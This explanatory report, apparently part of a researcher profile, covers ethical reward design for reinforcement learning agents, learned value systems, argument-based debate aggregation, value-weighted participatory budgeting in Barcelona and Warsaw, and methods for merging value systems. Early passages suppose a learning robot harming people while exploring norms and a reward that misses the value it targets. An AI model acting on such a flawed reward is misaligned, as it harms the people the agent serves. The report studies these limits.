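The original theorem establishes that no unethical policy in the finished environment yields as much reward as the ethical-optimal one. Whether an agent behaves well also depends on whether it learns the optimal policy. Q-learning will find this policy with enough training, and in the civility game the returns settled within 1,500 episodes. Until then, the agent can break the norms, and it learns about the penalties by incurring them. This does no harm in a simulation, but a robot learning civility in the street would throw rubbish at people while it was still learning.

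The theorem also assumes that one policy can obey every norm and earn the most praise possible. If the most praiseworthy act requires breaking a norm, no such policy exists, and the weighted sum only trades praise against penalties. In 2022, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set moral dilemmas aside, citing the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a true dilemma has good reasons for every option, so a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. This may be right for evenly balanced dilemmas, but it does not help when two norms conflict and one clearly matters more, which is presumably more common. The method for ranked values can handle some of these conflicts if the designer has ranked the values correctly.

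Above all, the ethical reward has to capture the value, and the gathering game shows how it can fail to. In the population with one inefficient agent, that agent's individual return fell from −7.9 under the reference behaviour to −18.1 in the finished environment, while the efficient agents' returns rose slightly. The inefficient agent still nearly always survived, but it probably spent longer short of apples. The ethical reward counts donations by agents with enough to spare, but not how soon help arrives. By that measure, the agents were as beneficent as the reference even though the inefficient agent was worse off.

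The researchers separate the problem of deciding which values a machine should have from the problem of making sure it acts on them, and they work on the second. They are also wary of choosing those values by having the machine observe people, because a machine that copies people learns their habits, which may not be ethical, and never gets an explicit statement of the norms. They argue that a robot sent to buy something should never steal it, and that watching shoppers is not a reliable way to establish such a rule.

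Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to answer part of this objection. Their method does learn from people's choices, but it produces an explicit reward for each value. It first learns what a value means from people's judgements of which of two courses of action serves the value better, and by how much. It then infers from an agent's behaviour how much weight the agent gives each value.

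In one test, simulated firefighters balanced professionalism against saving as many people as possible. In another, simulated drivers chose routes through part of Shanghai's road network according to sustainability, comfort and efficiency. The learned value systems predicted which of two courses of action an agent would prefer in more than 99% of cases for the firefighters and at least 95% for the drivers.

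The method estimated the drivers' weights less accurately. It assigned sustainability a weight of 15% for one driver who gave it none, because fast roads also save fuel and several sets of weights explain the same routes. All the agents were simulated and designed to act on their values, so it is not known how well the method would work with people. Its output could in principle serve as the ethical reward in an embedding. The guarantee would then apply to the learned reward, including any mistakes in it, and the worry about copying bad habits would remain.

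In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026), Aleks Knoks of the University of Luxembourg and Marija Slavkovik of the University of Bergen draw on philosophy to ask when it makes sense to call a learning agent's behaviour moral. They answer that there must be a separate reward function for morality, against which one can judge actions and policies. A system that blends moral penalties with ordinary rewards from the start has no such standard. They find the work of Rodriguez-Soto and his colleagues much closer to what philosophy requires than two other approaches they examine, because it has a separate function for each value and so allows for different kinds of moral reason.

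One of their two objections to the version with ranked values is that the ranking is the same in every situation, whereas most philosophers think that the importance of a moral consideration varies. Saving a drowning child matters more than keeping a promise to meet a friend for dinner, but in other circumstances keeping a promise might matter more than someone's welfare.

Knoks and Slavkovik also argue that achievement is a matter of self-interest rather than a moral value, so a designer who ranks it above a moral value is training the agent to put its task before morality. This is easy to fix, since a designer can always rank achievement last, as the versions with a single moral value do in effect. The objection is also weaker in the vehicle example if achievement outranks only comfort, since few people would call a bumpy ride immoral. The fixed ranking is harder to correct, because the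 designer would have to specify how the order changes with the circumstances.

López-Sánchez is still working in this area. The title of her Momentum project, *Learning ethics to guide AI decisions*, suggests that it deals with where the ethical knowledge comes from, which ethical embedding leaves to the designer. She also co-wrote a 2025 workshop paper on ethical self-critique in language models, in which a model examines its own answers on ethical grounds. A language model can produce too many different texts for anyone to compute a convex hull of its policies, so the exact guarantee of 2021 cannot be obtained for it.

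## Citizen participation and public statements on AI

The methods for selecting norms and for training ethical agents both need to be given a value system. López-Sánchez has worked with Barcelona's participation platform, where thousands of people say what they want, and the city council funded one of her projects on it every year from 2018 to 2025.

### Decidim and the city's projects

Decidim, Catalan for "we decide", is open-source software that Barcelona's residents use to make proposals, debate them, and vote on how to spend part of the public budget. López-Sánchez led the first seven projects and co-led the eighth, according to her page at the Universitat de Barcelona.

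| Year | Project | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Can we make Decidim Barcelona smart? | Study which AI techniques the platform could use |
| 2019 | Smart decisions | Apply AI to debates and participatory budgets |
| 2020 | AI applied to the Decidim Barcelona platform | Apply AI to the platform in general |
| 2021 | AI applied to Decidim Barcelona debates | Apply AI to debates |
| 2022 | Decidim-bot | Build a chatbot that supports participation |
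| 2023 | assist-Decidim | Design a virtual assistant |
| 2024 | PrepParticip2.0 | Develop a new model of participatory budgeting |
| 2025 | Consensus budgets | Make participatory budgets more representative |

Most of these short projects ran from April to December. The university page lists no results for them, and it is unclear whether the city put any of the tools into service.

In October 2019 López-Sánchez gave a talk in Vilnius on analysing Decidim debates with a framework she had developed with Jordi Ganzer Ripoll and Rodríguez-Aguilar. In 2023 she supervised two final-year student projects on chatbots, one for Decidim, and gave a short talk at the Decidim Fest conference on whether a chatbot can encourage participation. From January 2023 to March 2024 she sat on the elected coordination committee of the Decidim community. She also took part in a study of public attitudes to automated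 decisions in participatory democracy, led by José Luis Fernández Martínez of CSIC.

### Drawing a verdict from a debate

A vote on a proposal leaves out the reasons people gave for and against it. In his doctorate at King's College London, Ganzer Ripoll looked for ways to take those reasons into account. Simon Parsons and Natalia Criado were his official supervisors, and López-Sánchez and Rodríguez-Aguilar supervised him unofficially. The date on the cover of his thesis is April 2021, but the date in López-Sánchez's list of students is 8 August 2022.

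Ganzer Ripoll (2021), in *Collective reasoning on multi-agent debates*, represents a debate as a network of arguments. Each argument attacks or defends another argument or the proposal, and each participant accepts the argument, rejects it or stays undecided.

In one example, three neighbours discuss a norm that they should take fixed turns to clear leaves from the street at 6 a.m. Two arguments attack the norm by objecting that the schedule is too rigid and that 6 a.m. is too early. A third defends it on the grounds that it shares the work fairly. The objection that 6 a.m. is too early also defends the objection that the schedule is too rigid, since a late riser would want to change the schedule.

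| | The norm | Too rigid | Too early | Fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Bart | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| Cathy | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| Majority | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |

To check whether a set of opinions is coherent, Ganzer Ripoll counts the support for each argument and the opposition to it:

support = accepted defenders + rejected attackers

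opposition = accepted attackers + rejected defenders

Anyone who accepts an argument should give it at least as much support as opposition, and anyone who rejects it should do the reverse. This is more lenient than classical argumentation theory, in which nobody can rationally accept both an argument and one that attacks it. Two of the three neighbours, Alan and Bart, are coherent. Cathy is not, because she rejects "too rigid" but accepts "too early", the only argument that bears on it. The majority's opinions match hers, so a simple majority vote on each argument produces an incoherent result.

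Ganzer Ripoll therefore defined three other methods, which combine the direct opinions on an argument with the opinions on the arguments attached to it. One gives priority to direct opinions, another to the attached arguments, and the third weighs both equally. The choice of method can change the verdict. Suppose the neighbours first accept "too early" and "fair", which have no other arguments attached to them. If attached arguments have priority, the neighbours must then accept "too rigid" as well. The norm now has two accepted attackers and one accepted defender, so it fails, although two of the three neighbours want it. If both kinds of opinion count equally, they cancel out on "too rigid" and leave it undecided. The norm then has one accepted argument on each side, so it passes because most direct opinions favour it.

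Ganzer Ripoll considers it more important for such a method to produce a coherent result than to respect unanimity or have any other property. If everyone accepted two arguments, one of which attacked the other, he would prefer a method that rejected one of them. That is hard to defend on a public platform, where citizens would see a program reject an argument they all accept.

Cathy's opinions are also less odd than they appear in the test. She can think 6 a.m. is too early and still like a fixed schedule if she disagrees that one argument defends the other. A second model in the thesis allows for this by letting participants also judge the links between statements, so it does not assume that people agree on those links. *A Model to Support Collective Reasoning* (2023), by Ganzer, Criado and colleagues, presents this version.

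Ganzer-Ripoll, Criado and colleagues (2019) found that the first model reaches a decision in reasonable time for debates of the size now common online. Manipulation is a more serious obstacle than computing time, and Ganzer Ripoll left it outside the scope of his thesis. If the arguments attached to a proposal count toward the decision, a group could try to defeat the proposal by posting the same objection in several versions.

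### Dividing a budget by votes and values

In participatory budgeting, residents propose projects and vote on which ones the government should fund. The practice began in Brazil in the 1980s, and by 2019 there were more than 10,000 such processes worldwide. In Barcelona's process for 2020–2023, about 40,000 people took part in distributing €30 million among the city's ten districts. The city ranked each district's projects by votes and funded them from the top down, skipping any that cost more than the remaining money.

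Serramià, López-Sánchez and colleagues (2023), in *Value Alignment in Participatory Budgeting*, proposed choosing projects by the government's values as well as by votes. They presented the method at the AAMAS conference in May 2024. As in Serramià's work on norms, each project has a variable x, which is 1 if the city funds it and 0 if not. There are now two totals to maximise:

citizen support = sum of x × votes

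value alignment = sum of x × alignment

The total cost must stay within the budget, and incompatible or overlapping projects cannot both receive money.

A project's alignment is the sum of the weights of the values it promotes. The researchers took these weights from the city's spending, assuming that a government spends most on what it values most. Social welfare received €403.2 million of the €2,065.6 million they counted, so its weight is 0.195. Equality has a weight of 0.190 and ecology 0.119. A project to renew greenery and a children's area promotes both equality and ecology, so its alignment is 0.309. The method can also count the values a project harms, but for the real data the researchers recorded only whether the city had filed a project under the relevant category.

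Usually, no single selection has both the most votes and the highest alignment. The researchers therefore compute the Pareto front, which contains every selection where neither total can be raised without lowering the other. They then apply one of two rules from bargaining theory, treating citizens and government as the two parties. The Nash rule picks the selection with the largest product of the two totals. Their version of the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule picks the selection that comes closest to giving both parties the same percentage of the most each could get.

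In the Sants district, which had €3.6 million to spend, the results were:

| How projects are chosen | Projects funded | Share of maximum votes | Share of maximum alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The city's actual ranking | 5 | 60.4% | 24% |
| Most votes in total | 11 | 100% | 86.6% |
| Nash rule | 11 | 98.2% | 90.5% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky rule | 12 | 90.1% | 95.2% |
| Highest alignment | 11 | 85.9% | 100% |

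Most of the improvement over the city's ranking comes from maximising the total number of votes, which raises alignment from 24% to 86.6% without considering values. The ranking funds a popular project even if the same money could have paid for several cheaper ones with more votes between them. Maximising votes drops the second most popular project, a €1.6 million sports ground renovation with 2,890 votes, as do all the other optimised selections. A higher vote total does not necessarily mean that more people get something they want, since each person could vote for several projects.

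The values make a difference in the last few percentage points. The Nash rule changes the selection with the most votes only by replacing a "superblock" (a group of streets where traffic is restricted) with the pedestrianisation of another street, which lowers the total by 378 votes. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also drops the most popular project, a set of park improvements that received 3,351 votes, and funds changing rooms and work on a street, which together received 1,601.

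The first of these swaps depends on how the city classified the two projects. It filed the superblock under ecology and the pedestrianisation under social welfare, which has a higher weight, although both take space from cars. Yet Serramià and colleagues, in explaining their method, use pedestrianisation as an example of a measure that promotes environmentalism. If the city had filed both under ecology, there would have been no reason to swap them.

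Spending is also only a rough guide to what a government values. Health care has the lowest weight of the ten values, 0.012, presumably because the Catalan government, not the city, runs the health service. Alignment does not depend on a project's cost, so €70,000 LED screens for a sports facility count as much towards sport as the €1.6 million renovation. A proposer could gain alignment by splitting one project into several. The researchers assume that nobody has done so and recommend combining related proposals before the vote.

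Across all ten districts, the Nash rule kept an average of 98.3% of the maximum votes and reached 96.6% of the maximum alignment. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule kept 96.7% and reached 97.3%. The researchers repeated the exercise with Warsaw's 2021 budget, which covered 18 districts and the city as a whole. Both rules averaged between 96.5% and 97.3% on both measures. The rules lost few votes partly because citizens and governments in the two cities wanted similar things. In Warsaw's city-wide budget, choosing by alignment alone would have kept only 71.9% of the votes.

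Serramià and colleagues argue that participatory budgeting should take account of the government's values because voters elected it, while few people take part in the process. They say an elected government indirectly represents residents who did not vote on the projects, and that it might put more money into the process if its values counted. The argument has some force in Barcelona, where 40,000 participants are a small part of the population. But the government already decides the rest of the budget, usually at least 90% of the total, and participatory budgeting exists to let residents decide something themselves. Giving the government more influence over the participatory share could make taking part less attractive.

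### Merging different people's values

The weights could come from residents instead, if there were a fair way to combine their different value systems. López-Sánchez and colleagues first published a method for this in 2022, in *Towards Pluralistic Value Alignment*. A second article, *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024), describes alignment with many people's values as a core problem for trustworthy AI. Enrico Liscio, then a doctoral student at Delft, visited López-Sánchez in Barcelona in autumn 2022.

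The 2022 method uses ℓp-regression, a technique that finds the result with the smallest total distance from everyone's starting position. The number p determines how much large distances count. For a single value, the shared weight x is the number that minimises

|x − first person's weight|^p + |x − second person's weight|^p + …

and so on for everyone in the group. Suppose two people give ecology a weight of 0 and a third gives it 1:

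| p | Shared weight | Distance from the third person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| no upper limit | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With p = 1, the majority gets exactly what it wants and the third person gets nothing. As p grows, the largest distance dominates the sum, so the result moves towards the person furthest from it. In the limit, the result makes the largest distance as small as possible.

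Protecting the person worst served can give one person with extreme views a large influence on the result. If 999 people gave ecology a weight of 0 and one person gave it 1, the result would approach 0.5 as p increases, compared with 0.001 at p = 2. Choosing p is itself a moral decision about how far a majority should give way.

According to *Finding our common moral values* (2025), only one method for merging value systems existed in 2025, most likely this one. Hernández-Sánchez, Criado and colleagues have since proposed an alternative in *Decentralized Value Systems Agreements* (2026), which takes into account how far each person is willing to concede and looks for a set of agreements instead of one shared system. On data from a public consultation and a European values survey, individuals were substantially better off than under existing methods. This is expected if people with different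 values no longer have to share a single compromise. However, a city dividing one budget would still need a single set of weights.

### Interviews, essays and public debate

López-Sánchez explained her approach to a general audience in January 2024, in El País' *Ethical machines?*. She distinguished rules, which prohibit, from values, which also encourage good actions such as making a donation. She expects a self-driving car to take her to work by a fast route without running anyone over, but also to yield to pedestrians, keep a safe distance and not use the horn aggressively: "It's not just about not breaking the rules; it's about doing things well." For a system that decides who gets health insurance, she wanted an algorithm "that treats all the people it assesses equally".

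She said values should be built into machines because machines now make decisions that affect people, and those decisions should be "aligned with what we understand to be correct". To find values that people share, her group studies sociological surveys and international texts such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Such a declaration could provide the protection for minorities that was missing from the Albanian adoption example.

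López-Sánchez wrote an essay on democracy for a series on governing AI that the Palau Macaya, a cultural centre in Barcelona, ran from November 2020 to April 2021. Its title is a question about whether artificial intelligence is the solution to our democratic model. The budgeting paper she wrote with Serramià is a partial answer, since it presents optimisation as a way to balance elected government with direct participation.

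López-Sánchez has also worked on autonomous weapons. She belonged to a research group on law, AI and robotics that studied how international rules could govern such weapons, including who controls them and whether private companies may have them. The International Catalan Institute for Peace funded the project. In November 2017 she attended a United Nations expert meeting on the subject in Geneva, and in July 2018 the Richardson Institute at Lancaster University published her chapter *Some insights on Artificial Intelligence Autonomy in Military Technologies*. In 2022 she made a video on AI and war for a Barcelona civic centre; its title is a question about who does the shooting now. It is not clear from these activities alone which weapons or uses she would ban.

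In 2026 Spain's public broadcaster, RTVE, interviewed her twice about women in science, first for a 7 March evening news item on why women are a minority in the field and then for a 9 May report on lost talent in the weekly programme *Informe Semanal*. On 12 May she discussed value alignment on a local station, Radio Desvern. She also describes her career to schoolchildren through #100tifiques, an initiative that brings female scientists into classrooms, and spoke to 51 twelve-year-olds in March 2026. She wrote a chapter for *Life Stories of Women in Academia* (2021) and belongs to the women's group of the Catalan Association of Artificial Intelligence.

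The El País article does not quote her on catastrophic AI risk or on pausing AI development, and her university page lists no talk, interview or essay devoted to either.
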